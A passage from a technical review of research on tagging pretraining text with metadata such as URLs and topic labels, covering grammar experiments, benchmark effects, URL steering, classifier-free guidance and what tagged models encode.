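$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of parameters that the sources have in common, a measure of how similar they are. With five sources and half the parameters shared, the ratio is 0.77. In their simplified language model, the only parameters specific to a source are the few numbers that represent its label, so $\beta$ is close to 1 and the ratio close to $1/\sqrt{K}$. With ten sources, the joint model's guaranteed error would be about a third of that of the separate models.

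The proofs assume that the examples are independent and correctly labeled, that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit. They also compare upper bounds, which need not be close to the actual errors. Simulations with normal distributions followed the predicted pattern. With image generators trained on 3 or 10 classes of photographs, the joint model beat the separate ones in all eight settings, by 1% to 10% on a standard measure of image quality.

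The theory doesn't explain MeCo, however, because it doesn't compare a model trained with labels to one trained without them. Nobody pretrains a separate language model for each website, and ordinary pretraining already shares all its parameters across sources. The theory does explain why a developer would rather label sources than train a separate model on each. The evidence that grouping itself helps is still empirical, and comes mainly from Princeton's experiments with random strings and model-written topics. But EPFL's 576 topic and format classes grouped the corpus just as sensibly and gave no improvement.

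### Extra information during training

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, study a setting closer to that of a tagged model. They ask how much a model gains from helpful text that it reads during training but never has to predict and doesn't have at test time. They cite URL tags as one example.

Their task is a made-up five-step translation. At each step, the program shifts a string of characters by one place and then replaces every pair of characters with a pair from a new alphabet, following a phrasebook. With 10 characters per alphabet, a phrasebook has 100 rules, so the whole task has 500. A learner who sees only the original string and the final translation never sees any single rule applied.

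The researchers started from a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They first taught it to follow phrasebooks supplied in the prompt, using many random sets of rules so that it couldn't memorise one. They then fixed one set of phrasebooks and trained on 10,000 to 1 million examples. They put the relevant rules in the prompt and computed the loss only on the answer. In the most successful variant, they removed a growing share of the rules during training, and the prompts contained none by 60% of the way through.

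That model learned to translate without any rules in the prompt, using about a tenth as many examples as ordinary training. A simpler version, which dropped a random 20% of the rules throughout training, also translated perfectly without rules at the end. Training failed when the rules were wrong, when the prompt always contained all of them, or when the model had not first learned to use a phrasebook. The model stored a rule only if leaving it out raised the loss during training. A model trained only on tagged text has a similar problem, because it never has to predict text without the tags.

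Zhu and colleagues prove that, for $n$ characters and $d$ steps, gradient-based learning without the rules needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with $d$. With the rules in the prompt, a search procedure needs on the order of $n^6 d \log d$ samples. If only one rule is missing, an error in the answer points to that rule, which has only $n^2$ possible forms. If many are missing, the error could come from any of them, and the gradient gives little information about how to correct them. These results hold for a simplified model that already works through the translation in the right order. The proof for gradient descent covers only two steps, and beyond that Zhu and colleagues rely on a conjecture and simulations.

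A web address resembles the phrasebook in that it removes some of the uncertainty about each document, so a surprising word can teach the model about the subject instead of about what kind of page it is reading. But a domain name, unlike a phrasebook, doesn't contain what the model has to learn. The Llama model could also use its phrasebooks before the main training began, whereas a model in pretraining starts from random parameters and has to learn what its tags mean along the way. The exponential saving on a cipher therefore doesn't tell us how large the saving on web text will be.

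### Thirty-two grammars

The tag's help comes with a drawback, which Higuchi and colleagues set out to measure. They needed text whose hidden properties they controlled completely, so they generated it with probabilistic context-free grammars. To build a string, the program starts with one symbol, replaces it with two or three others, replaces each of those in turn, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. The grammar is called probabilistic because the program picks a rule at random when several apply to a symbol.

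A tiny grammar with two levels, and two possible sets of rules at each level, shows the idea. The starting symbol is S.

| Rule at level 1 | Rules at level 2 | Resulting string |
|---|---|---|
| S becomes A B | A becomes 00, B becomes 01 | 0001 |
| S becomes B A | A becomes 00, B becomes 01 | 0100 |
| S becomes A B | A becomes 11, B becomes 101 | 11101 |
| S becomes B A | A becomes 11, B becomes 101 | 10111 |

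A reader who knows the rules but not which ones produced a string can tell the level 2 choice from the first character and the level 1 choice from the second, which makes the rest of the string certain. A tag naming both choices would make the whole string certain from the start.

The experiment's 32 grammars shared a five-level design, with one choice of rule set at each level. Each set contained several rules, so a single grammar could produce many sentences. Each level multiplied the length by two or three, which gave sentences of 32 to 243 tokens. Tags revealed the first one, the first three or all five of the choices. In each tagged run, half the sentences had tags containing only placeholders, which kept the layout of every sequence the same. The models used the Llama architecture with 12 layers, and the loss excluded the tag.

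Higuchi and colleagues then tested the models with placeholders instead of the tag. They gave each model the opening of a sentence, let it write the rest, and checked whether the grammar could have produced the result. The check pooled both sets of rules at every level, so it accepted any sentence the combined rules allow. The table gives the share of correct sentences.

| Choices revealed by the tag in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
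|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Given five tokens, the model trained with full tags never finished a sentence correctly, while the model trained without tags succeeded four times out of five. Given 25 tokens, the two did about equally well. Full tags scored 0.830 and no tags 0.816, a gap smaller than the spread of about 0.03 that the researchers report for each figure. Given 50 tokens, the model trained without tags was ahead, but by a margin that was also too small to matter.

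Partial tags give better evidence that tags can help. At 25 tokens, revealing one or three of the choices raised the share of correct sentences from 0.816 to about 0.88, a gain of roughly twice the spread. Revealing one choice also caused almost no loss of accuracy at five tokens. The gains with long prompts therefore came from tags that left the model to infer part of the grammar.

To test whether the models' activations encoded which grammar they were in, the researchers trained probes to predict the rule choices from activations averaged over five consecutive tokens. A prediction counted as correct only if every choice was right, which happens by chance once in 32 attempts for all five levels. On the first five tokens, probes on the models trained with three or five choices revealed did no better than chance, while those on the untagged model did clearly better. Most of the gap had closed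 by 50 to 100 tokens. The pattern was similar in all four layers examined.

### What a tagged document does not teach

Higuchi and colleagues explain the result with their mixture formula for untagged prompts, $p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$. To continue a prompt $x$ well, a model must estimate both where the prompt came from, $p(c \mid x)$, and how each source would continue it, $p(y \mid x, c)$. An untagged document trains both estimates at once, because the model sees only the text and its error depends on their product. A tagged document supplies $c$, so it doesn't train the model to identify the source. But it trains $p(y \mid x, c)$ more effectively, because the model doesn't spread its learning over sources that don't apply.

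Suppose a corpus is half text from a cookery site and half from a chemistry textbook. A prompt comes from the cookery site, and the right next word is "pan", which never appears in the textbook. If every five words of the prompt are four times as likely on the cookery site as in the textbook, then five words give odds of 4 to 1 that the prompt is from the cookery site, and 25 words give odds of $4^5$ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

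Suppose also that the model trained without tags uses this evidence perfectly, but has learned the cookery site less well and gives "pan" a probability of 0.5 there. The model trained with tags gives "pan" 0.6 on the cookery site, but uses only a third of the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up. Its odds are about 1.6 to 1 after five words and 10 to 1 after 25.

| | Prompt of 5 words | Prompt of 25 words |
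|---|---|---|
| Untagged training: probability that the source is the cookery site | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Untagged training: probability of "pan" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tagged training: probability that the source is the cookery site | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Tagged training: probability of "pan" | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The same tagged model does worse than the other model on the short prompt and better on the long one. With enough text, even a model that is poor at inference can identify the source, and performance then depends on what the model has learned about that source. This explanation also fits the results with partial tags. When a tag reveals only one choice out of five, tagged sentences still give the model practice at inferring the other four. Higuchi and colleagues therefore advise against tags that contain much more information than a model could infer from a typical prompt.

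One set of their measurements fits this account badly. If tagged training makes a model worse at continuing short openings and better at continuing long ones, its loss should be higher near the start of a sentence and lower further on. They measured the untagged loss at five positions between 0 and 50, and the four models' losses never differed by more than 0.0005. They attribute the equal average loss to a trade-off between the two parts of the formula, but it would be a strange coincidence for the two parts to cancel almost exactly at all five positions.

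The zero at five tokens is also hard to reconcile with those losses. A model that completes only 1% of sentences correctly must have a loss, summed over the rest of the sentence, at least $\ln 100 = 4.6$ above the best possible. Over the longest sentences, that averages about 0.02 per token, roughly 40 times the largest difference measured. So the untagged model would have to be just as far from the best possible loss and still finish four in five sentences correctly.

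The score of zero may be due to how the sentences were generated. If the model always took its most likely token, a slight preference for the wrong rule would produce an error every time, whereas sampling from its probabilities would produce the error only some of the time. Even the untagged model scored 0.000 from a one-token prompt, which is also a sign of this, since a model that samples well should do about as well from one token as from five. The grammar study is good evidence that tags can make a model worse at handling short prompts, and the probes support this independently of how the sentences were generated, but the study is weaker evidence that the model loses the ability entirely.

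### Zero-shot and five-shot scores

Fan and colleagues scored the EPFL models both without worked examples and with five, which allows a rough check on real text. A zero-shot question is often only a sentence or two long, and adding five solved examples makes the prompt several times longer. All the scores below are averages over the same nine benchmarks, with no real metadata in the prompt.

| Metadata in training | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
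|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty tags | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score, rounded | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| URL, then a cooldown (MeCo) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

The model trained with URLs beat ordinary training by 1.1 points with five examples in the prompt, but by only 0.2 without them. Fan and colleagues read this as confirmation of the grammar study. The rest of the table also supports them, though they don't discuss it. Adding the examples did not raise the average of either model trained without real metadata, but it raised the averages of the other four by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Without examples, all of those four except the URL model scored below ordinary training, and with examples they at best matched it. The grammar models trained with full tags showed the same pattern.

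The weakness is clearest on two benchmarks. On zero-shot WinoGrande, where each question is a single short sentence, the two models without real metadata scored 57.1% and 56.6%. All seven models trained with metadata, including three that combined several kinds, scored lower, between 53.4% and 56.5%. On zero-shot CommonsenseQA, all seven scored below the 42.3% from ordinary training, though the URL model was only 0.7 points behind.

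WinoGrande also accounts for much of the URL model's poor zero-shot result. The URL model lost 2.7 points there but gained 0.6 on average over the other eight benchmarks. With five examples, it gained 1.2 on those eight. So URLs do help more when the prompt is longer, but the overall averages understate their benefit on short prompts. PIQA, which also has short questions, showed the URL model's largest zero-shot gain, at 2.1 points.

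Worked examples also weaken the comparison as a test of the theory, because they do more than lengthen the prompt. They show the model the answer format, and a model that has learned to use a tag at the start of a document may be better at using whatever comes first. A cleaner test would keep the questions zero-shot and put plain text of varying length before them, some from a suitable source and some not.

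Real tags also did far less damage than the artificial ones, even though EPFL left only 10% of its text untagged and the grammar study left half. One likely reason is that a grammar tag determines the whole structure of a sentence, so withholding it removes a much larger share of the information than withholding a web address. Naming one grammar out of 32 lowers the total loss by 3.5 units, or about 5% for a sentence of 100 tokens. Naming a web domain that accounts for one document in a million lowers it by about 14 units, but that is only 0.5% for a web page of 1,000 tokens.

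The grammar study mixed tagged and untagged sentences throughout training and had no cooldown, so it does not show what a cooldown would repair. In principle, a cooldown is the right remedy, because a model practices inferring the source on every untagged document, and a cooldown contains only untagged documents. In Princeton's experiments, a cooldown more than made up for the average loss from tags-only training, but those scores came from five-shot prompts, where inferring the source is easiest. EPFL's model with a cooldown still scored 0.5 points below ordinary training when prompts had no examples, though this was a single run and its test prompts may have contained special tokens that the cooldown text lacked. Repeating the grammar experiment with a cooldown would take little compute, since its models are small, and would show whether a cooldown teaches a model to identify a text's source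 from its first five tokens.

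## Steering outputs by supplying a URL

A model trained on text tagged with URLs learns what kind of text tends to follow each URL. After training, a user can steer the model's output by putting a URL before the prompt, which Gao and colleagues call conditional inference. Their MeCo models still respond to URLs even though the cooldown, the last tenth of training, contained none.

### From address to output

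The user first picks an address whose pages would resemble the desired output. It can be a real site or an invented one. The user then writes it exactly as the training documents had it, with the prompt below:

```
URL: www.factquizmaster.com

[worked examples, if any, and the question]
```

The model then generates text as usual, with the address in its input throughout. The format matters because the model learned to use an address as a sign of the source only in that position. For the EPFL models, the address goes between the two special tokens that mark a tag.

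Invented URLs can work, as they did for CTRL, because the model was trained on many real URLs that contain "fact" or "quiz", along with their pages.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains the effect by applying the mixture formula for untagged prompts to a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. When the source is an input, the weights $p(c \mid x)$ drop out of the formula, so a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can no longer make the model write like a Reddit user. This is an idealisation for MeCo, because its tag is only a few tokens at the top of the prompt and the rest of the prompt still influences the output. *Steerable by Design* feeds the signal in through a separate encoder, so that text in the prompt can't overwrite it.

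### Benchmark scores with invented addresses

Gao and colleagues made up a URL for each of their ten benchmarks, using the same one for both sets of ARC questions. They chose the URLs without trial and error, to avoid tuning them to the test questions, and put them before the usual five-shot prompts. The average score of the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7% to 55.8%.

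The table gives the change on seven of the benchmarks, in points, compared with the same model and no address.

| Benchmark | Invented address | Ordinary model | MeCo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | www.factcheckfun.com | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | www.quizsmart.com | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | www.factquizmaster.com | +0.2 | +0.4 |
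| HellaSwag | www.wikihowquiz.com | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | www.testprepportal.com | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | −1.3 | −1.5 |

The three largest changes are almost the same for both models, so training on tags can't have caused them. Perhaps any quiz-like heading shifts these scores a little. Most of MeCo's advantage must therefore come from PIQA, Social IQA and WinoGrande, where the URL raised its scores by about 0.7 points on average and slightly lowered the ordinary model's. The half-point gain in MeCo's average is also about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions. This experiment is weak evidence that invented URLs steer a model.

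Prompts without worked examples gave much larger effects. For these prompts, Gao and colleagues used two real sites, the trivia site factmonster.com and the anonymous message board 4chan, which they describe as known for offensive content. All scores are for the MeCo model.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
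| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site's URL raised the CommonsenseQA score by 6.2 points, or about 62 more correct answers out of 1,000. Even if the URL changed the outcome on a fifth of the questions, the gain would exceed four standard errors. The paper's introduction attributes a 6% gain on this kind of question to the invented factquizmaster.com, but the matching result comes from the real site. The message board's URL lowered all four scores, though only the 2.9-point drop on ARC-Easy is much larger than the likely noise.

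These results fit the finding that models trained on tags struggle with short prompts, since a URL supplies the evidence about the source that a short prompt lacks. With factmonster.com and no examples, the model scored higher on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA than it did with five examples and no URL, but lower on the other two benchmarks. The zero-shot experiment did not include an ordinary model for comparison, so some of the gain may again come from a heading that would help any model.

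Fan and colleagues found something similar with other labels. They gave their models a fitting tag for each benchmark, along with five worked examples. The tag raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.5% for the model trained with topic and format labels, and from 46.6% to 47.0% for the one trained with quality scores. CommonsenseQA accounted for close to half of the first gain and nearly all of the second. Without a tag, both models scored well below the 45.1% that ordinary training reached on that benchmark, and the tag brought them to 46.0% and 44.3%. Much of the tag's benefit therefore came from repairing damage caused by training on tags.

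### Toxicity with a Wikipedia tag

Benchmarks that compare fixed answers don't show what a model writes freely, so Gao and colleagues also sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens, prompting the model with either the start marker alone or the URL en.wikipedia.org. They scored each text with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

Supplying the URL lowered the average toxicity score of both the ordinary model and the MeCo model, and lowered it further for MeCo. Gao and colleagues describe the reduction as "several-fold" compared with inference without a URL. They show the scores in a bar chart and don't state the values in the text.

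Gao and colleagues mark the chart's axis in thousandths, so even the untagged averages are close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages this low probably depend on a small share of the texts. If about 20 of the 4,096 texts scored near 1 and the rest near 0, the average would be about 0.005. A several-fold reduction is still unlikely to be chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Encyclopedia prose may also score low partly because the classifier learned from comments and the prose doesn't sound like a comment.

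The experiment's larger limitation is that the model was given only a URL, so the URL had its greatest possible influence. If a user types an insult after the Wikipedia URL, the model has to continue a document unlike almost anything on Wikipedia. Whether the URL still reduces toxicity in that case is the more important question for a developer, and the experiment didn't test it.

### Source cues in ordinary models

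The ordinary model also became less toxic when given the Wikipedia URL, although it had never trained on tags. Its training text presumably contained many links, citations and copied pages that mention the URL, so it could learn what text tends to appear nearby. Conditional inference therefore strengthens a response that ordinary models already have.

Larger models show this response clearly. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, asked chat models and other language models questions with a phrase added at the end, such as an instruction to answer according to Wikipedia. To measure the effect, they cut each answer into overlapping strings of 25 characters, about five words, and counted the share that appears word for word in Wikipedia:

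$$\text{QUIP}(Y; C) = \frac{\text{number of strings in answer } Y \text{ that occur in corpus } C}{\text{number of strings in answer } Y}$$

Actual Wikipedia articles score 99.9%, and random documents from a mixed training corpus score about 17%. The table shows results for ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Phrase after the question | Share found in Wikipedia | Correct answers |
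|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| Don't use any information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 |

Naming Reddit reduced quotation from Wikipedia far more than forbidding Wikipedia did. The method also worked with other sources. Asking for answers grounded in the US tax code tripled the share of text quoted from it, from 4.4% to 13.3%. The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best Wikipedia phrase lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.6%.

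A high quotation score also doesn't guarantee that a single answer is true. Weller and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found fabricated content in about a fifth of those with the lowest quotation scores and 6% of those with the highest. When one model was asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about forest fires, it drew more on Wikipedia with the phrase in the prompt than without it, but both answers were wrong.

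The phrase's effect depended on model size and on instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The smaller OpenAI models tested quoted no more with the phrase than without it. At 11 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 quoted about twice as much with the phrase, while a version without that tuning barely changed.

A tag is useful for steering small base models because they don't yet follow requests written as ordinary sentences. Large assistants often do, so tagged pretraining may add less control as models get larger. This is an inference from two separate lines of work, since Weller and colleagues tested no models pretrained with tags.

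### Amplifying a tag

A tag changes the model's predictions, and the user can amplify the change with classifier-free guidance. This technique comes from image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*.

At every step the model runs twice, once with the tag and once without, and the sampling program combines the two predictions. If $x$ is the text so far, $c$ the tag and $w$ a candidate for the next token, the guided score is

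$$s(w) = \log p(w \mid x) + \gamma \left[ \log p(w \mid x, c) - \log p(w \mid x) \right]$$

The program then turns the scores back into probabilities. The guidance factor $\gamma$ controls how far the output moves from the untagged prediction. A factor of 0 ignores the tag, a factor of 1 gives ordinary conditional inference, and a factor above 1 moves the output past the ordinary conditional prediction. Negative factors push the output away from the tag.

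By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is the logarithm of the factor by which the token $w$ multiplies the probability that the text came from source $c$. Earlier methods for images needed a separate classifier to estimate this factor. Here the model provides the estimate itself, which is why the method is called classifier-free guidance.

Suppose the prompt is "Paris is known for its", the tag is a medical news site, and only three continuations are possible. The probabilities for factors 0 and 1 are invented, and the rest follow from the formula.

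| Guidance factor | "food" | "nightlife" | "hospitals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0 (no tag) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 (tag) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The tag makes "hospitals" four times as likely, from 0.10 to 0.40. Before rescaling, a factor of 1.5 multiplies the word's untagged probability by $4^{1.5} = 8$, and a factor of 4 multiplies it by 256. The most likely word changes from "food" to "hospitals" between factors 1 and 1.5.

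High factors can make a rare word the most likely output. For example, a fourth word, "catheters", might have a probability of 0.0001 without the tag and 0.005 with it. The tag makes it 50 times as likely, and the formula amplifies that ratio. Its probability is still under 3% at a factor of 1.5, but at a factor of 4 it reaches 96% and displaces "hospitals", even though it was unlikely in both predictions.

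Sanchez and colleagues used ordinary models and treated the whole prompt as the condition. Guidance in image models requires special training in which the caption is sometimes left out, but a language model can run on the text without its prompt. With a guidance factor of 1.5, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA and from 52.5% to 58.9% on ARC-Easy. WinoGrande scores fell for all 15 models they tested. On a set of Python programming problems, a small code model solved 11.0% on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% with a factor of 1.1 and 8.6% with a factor of 2.

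Guidance takes about as much compute as running a model twice the size, because each token requires two passes. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine tasks and found no significant difference on five, while each did better on two of the other four.

### The test at EPFL

Fan and colleagues applied guidance to their tags. Both passes include the prompt and differ only in the tag. Their models suit this method because a tenth of the training text had empty tags, which serve the same purpose as missing captions in image training.

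Fan and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice benchmarks because, they argued, guided scores are no longer genuine probabilities. Dropping them wasn't strictly necessary, since Sanchez and colleagues had scored such benchmarks with guidance. Instead, Fan and colleagues had the models continue 50 prompts on health and 50 on history for 64 tokens each. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every continuation from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The scores are averages over three runs, with a guidance factor of 1.5.

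| Prompts | Tag | Tagged training: no tag | Tag | Guided | Ordinary training: no tag | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Medical news URL | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 | 7.98 | 8.12 |
| Health | Topic and format | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 | 7.75 | 7.66 |
| Health | Quality score of 5 | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.09 |
| History | Britannica URL | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 | 4.88 | 6.45 |
| History | Topic and format | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 | 5.19 | 6.04 |
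| History | Quality score of 5 | 5.36 | 5.67 | 6.45 | 5.52 | 7.04 |

Adding a tag alone hardly changed the ratings, but guidance raised them in every row for the models trained with tags. Fan and colleagues conclude that these models are easier to steer than an ordinary one. With guidance, they beat the ordinary model in five of six rows. The exception is the quality tag on history prompts, where the ordinary model scored 7.04 and the model trained with tags scored 6.45.

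The ordinary model's untagged scores show how noisy the ratings are. Within each topic, the three rows should describe the same model continuing the same prompts, yet the averages range from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history. Differences of about 0.6 can therefore arise by chance, which is more than the reported standard deviations suggest. Only the topic and format tags beat the guided ordinary model by clearly more than 0.6, with margins of 1.4 points on health and 1.1 on history.

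Guidance raised the ordinary model's ratings on the history prompts by 1.3 points on average, the same as for the tagged models. The evidence that tagged models steer better comes mainly from the health prompts, where guidance did not help the ordinary model. That evidence is strongest for topic and format labels, which did not speed up training. This makes some sense, because a topic label describes the wanted text directly, while a URL only hints at it.

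Using GPT-4o as the judge adds further doubt. Its instructions asked it to check medical accuracy but to use only information in the prompt and the continuation, which left it little to check against. They also told it to ignore irrelevant parts if the relevant part continued the prompt well. A judge following these instructions will tend to reward text that sounds specific. For a prompt about common causes of balance problems in older people, the continuation without a tag got 5.5 for being general and repetitive, and the guided one got 9.0 for listing inner ear changes, Parkinson's disease, stroke and vitamin B12 deficiency. That list is sensible, but the ratings don't show how often such lists are sensible.

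Fan and colleagues also chose the factor of 1.5 by comparing the judge's scores at several settings, which may favour the models they tuned it on.

### Julius Caesar's jewellery

Guidance can make a model write confidently about the wrong subject. Fan and colleagues gave one model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and a tag for a personal blog on fashion and beauty, then varied the guidance factor.

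| Guidance factor | Reason given for the assassination |
|---|---|
| −2 | He had killed too many people and become too dangerous |
| 0 | He was trying to become king |
| 1 | His assassins feared a threat to their power |
| 2 | His taste in makeup |
| 4 | He wore too much jewellery |

At a factor of 1, the model still gave a sensible reason before moving on to Roman tunics and a stricter dress code. At 2, the tag had displaced the historical answer. Fan and colleagues present the outputs as humorous and as a sign of strong steering, but note that they also show the model's tendency to make things up. The failure follows from the formula, which favours words typical of a fashion blog and has no term for whether a statement is true.

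A reputable URL can change the style of a model's output without making its claims reliable. At ordinary guidance strength, Fan and colleagues had the model continue the prompt "Paris is known for" after different URLs. Given a medical news site, it praised the city's doctors and credited Paris with discovering insulin and the X-ray, though researchers discovered insulin in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. Given the *New York Times*, it produced a numbered list that incorrectly called Paris the largest city in Europe. Given Reddit, it became chatty and described a community of people who act out scenes from French films. Readers may be more likely to believe a false claim written in the style of a newspaper.

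### Base models and assistants

The models in these experiments have 1.5 or 1.6 billion parameters and have learned few facts, so it is hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from poor steering or missing knowledge. A larger model would have learned who discovered insulin, and a medical tag might then bring out that knowledge instead of only the style of a medical site. The appendix on tags in *Step 3.5 Flash* includes no steering tests that could settle this. It is also unclear how well guidance works after a cooldown on untagged text, because Princeton didn't use guidance and EPFL's steering tests didn't use a cooldown.

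Neither group tested whether steering survives post-training, which teaches the model a fixed format for starting conversations that doesn't include a URL. After post-training, a URL at the top of a prompt might still steer the model, or the model might ignore it or treat it as a page the user wants to discuss.

Guidance itself works on assistants. Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT4All, an open chat model, with system prompts such as one to answer sadly or enthusiastically. They used the model's default system prompt as the baseline instead of an empty prompt, so guidance exaggerated only the difference between the default and the new prompt. In a blind comparison with 611 votes, people judged that the guided answers followed the system prompt better 75% of the time at a factor of 3, with no loss of relevance to the user's question. Relevance started to fall at a factor of 4. However, the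 test used written instructions, and GPT4All had not been trained on source tags. To find out what tagged pretraining adds for users of an assistant, a developer would have to post-train two otherwise identical models, one pretrained with tags and one without, and give both the same instructions and URLs.

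## Marking reliability, genre and fiction

A user who steers a model with a URL has to know which sites to trust. Tagged pretraining might also teach the model which texts report facts, which tell stories and which are unreliable, so that it treats them differently even when a prompt has no tag. This is a stronger claim than that tags can steer a model, and there is less evidence for it.

### What a domain reveals

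Gao and colleagues list the 50 most common domains in DCLM. The table gives the shares of six of them, with examples of pages that their domain describes poorly.

| Domain | Share of documents | Typical page | Where the domain misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| en.wikipedia.org | 0.256% | Encyclopedia article | Plot summaries of novels and films |
| www.theguardian.com | 0.207% | News report | Reviews that quote fiction |
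| www.urbandictionary.com | 0.149% | Slang definition | Accurate definitions next to jokes |
| www.fanfiction.net | 0.148% | Story | Authors' notes about themselves |
| tvtropes.org | 0.069% | Description of a plot device | Statements true only inside a story |
| www.reddit.com | 0.063% | Forum thread | Expert advice next to invented anecdotes |

One fan fiction site supplies more than half as many documents to this corpus as English Wikipedia does, and its share of the tokens may be even higher, since stories tend to be long. But all 50 domains together supply only about 4.2% of the documents, so a model has to learn about most sources from much smaller sites.

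A domain is a good guide to genre only when a site publishes one kind of text. CTRL had a separate code for each Reddit forum, but a domain tag gives Reddit's legal advice and jokes the same label. A full URL would separate them, because Reddit's URLs contain the forum's name. Neither a domain nor a URL can separate a book review from a page of the novel it quotes, because one tag covers the whole document. A model could learn to treat a satirical site's domain differently, but a satirical column in an ordinary newspaper shares the newspaper's domain.

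Reliability is harder to learn than genre. A story is usually recognizable within a few sentences, but a page promoting a useless cure can read just like a page describing a real one. A model can tell the two pages apart only by comparing them with other documents, and pretraining doesn't directly reward that comparison. To predict the useless-cure page well, the model has to learn the page's claims, just as it learns the claims in an encyclopedia.

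A fiction label also does little to lower the training loss. If 5% of documents are fiction, the label contains, on average,

$$H = -0.05 \ln 0.05 - 0.95 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.20$$

units of information per document, which is the most it can take off a page's total loss of about 2,600. If a fiction label changes what a model later treats as true, it must do so indirectly, by changing how the model stores what it reads.

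### Labels for source, content and stability

Li and colleagues designed KoCo's labels to help a model distinguish stable facts from noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model labels each document in three ways, based on its text and URL.

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Source | Academic, publication, government, organization, industry, media, community, personal, codebase, other |
| Content | Instruction, textbook, reference, data, news, opinion, discussion, review, narrative nonfiction, narrative fiction, other |
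| Stability | Ephemeral (such as stock prices), decaying (software documentation), long-term (history), evergreen (mathematics) |

Besides these values, Qwen3-4B is also instructed to include the domain name and a short description of the text's importance and field in the tag. In the example in the instructions, the tag for a forum post on Newton's second law includes the site's name and describes the text as a core principle of basic physics, with evergreen stability. The tag goes before the document and is excluded from the training loss.

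None of the labels records whether a document is true. Li and colleagues deliberately chose descriptive categories over judgements of quality, partly to limit the tagging model's biases. A false account of a battle would therefore get the same long-term label as an accurate one. Models can also disagree about which label fits. On 1,000 documents, Qwen3-4B's labels matched those of larger commercial models about 82% of the time for source, 83% for content and 76% for stability.

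In their main experiment, Li and colleagues continued training the released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion tokens of labelled DCLM text. Its average on ten benchmarks, tested without labels, rose from 52.4% to 53.5%, whereas training on the same amount of plain text lowered it. About half of the rise came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. In their runs from scratch, a labelling model of only 110 million parameters gave similar results, so the gain probably doesn't come from knowledge passed on from Qwen3-4B through the labels.

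Li and colleagues also trained versions that each lacked one of the three labels. They conclude that every label makes its own contribution, but the average scores only ranged from 53.3% to 53.5%. Dropping the content label, the only one that separates fiction from nonfiction, lowered the average by 0.02 points. Dropping the stability label, which should help most in separating lasting facts from passing claims, raised the TruthfulQA score from 36.6% to 37.9%.

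Li and colleagues compared KoCo's activations on 20 stable factual statements and 20 opinions. The two groups formed separate clusters in KoCo but overlapped in an ordinary model. However, facts and opinions differ in wording, so a model could separate them by style alone. A harder test would include false statements written in a textbook style.

### Style and quality in the activations

*Beyond URLs* ran larger tests of what tagged models encode. The researchers trained probes to predict three properties of a text from a model's activations at the 100th token, or at the last token of shorter texts. For models with tags before the text, they left the tag empty, so the probes could not get the answer from a URL.

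The writing-style probe had to identify which of 13 authors wrote each of 2,157 *Guardian* articles. Models trained with URLs or with open-ended topic and format labels did best. Every article came from the same newspaper, so knowing the domain would not have helped the probe. Tagged training therefore seems to have improved the model's representation of writing style more generally. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the later layers, so the comparison is informative only in earlier ones.

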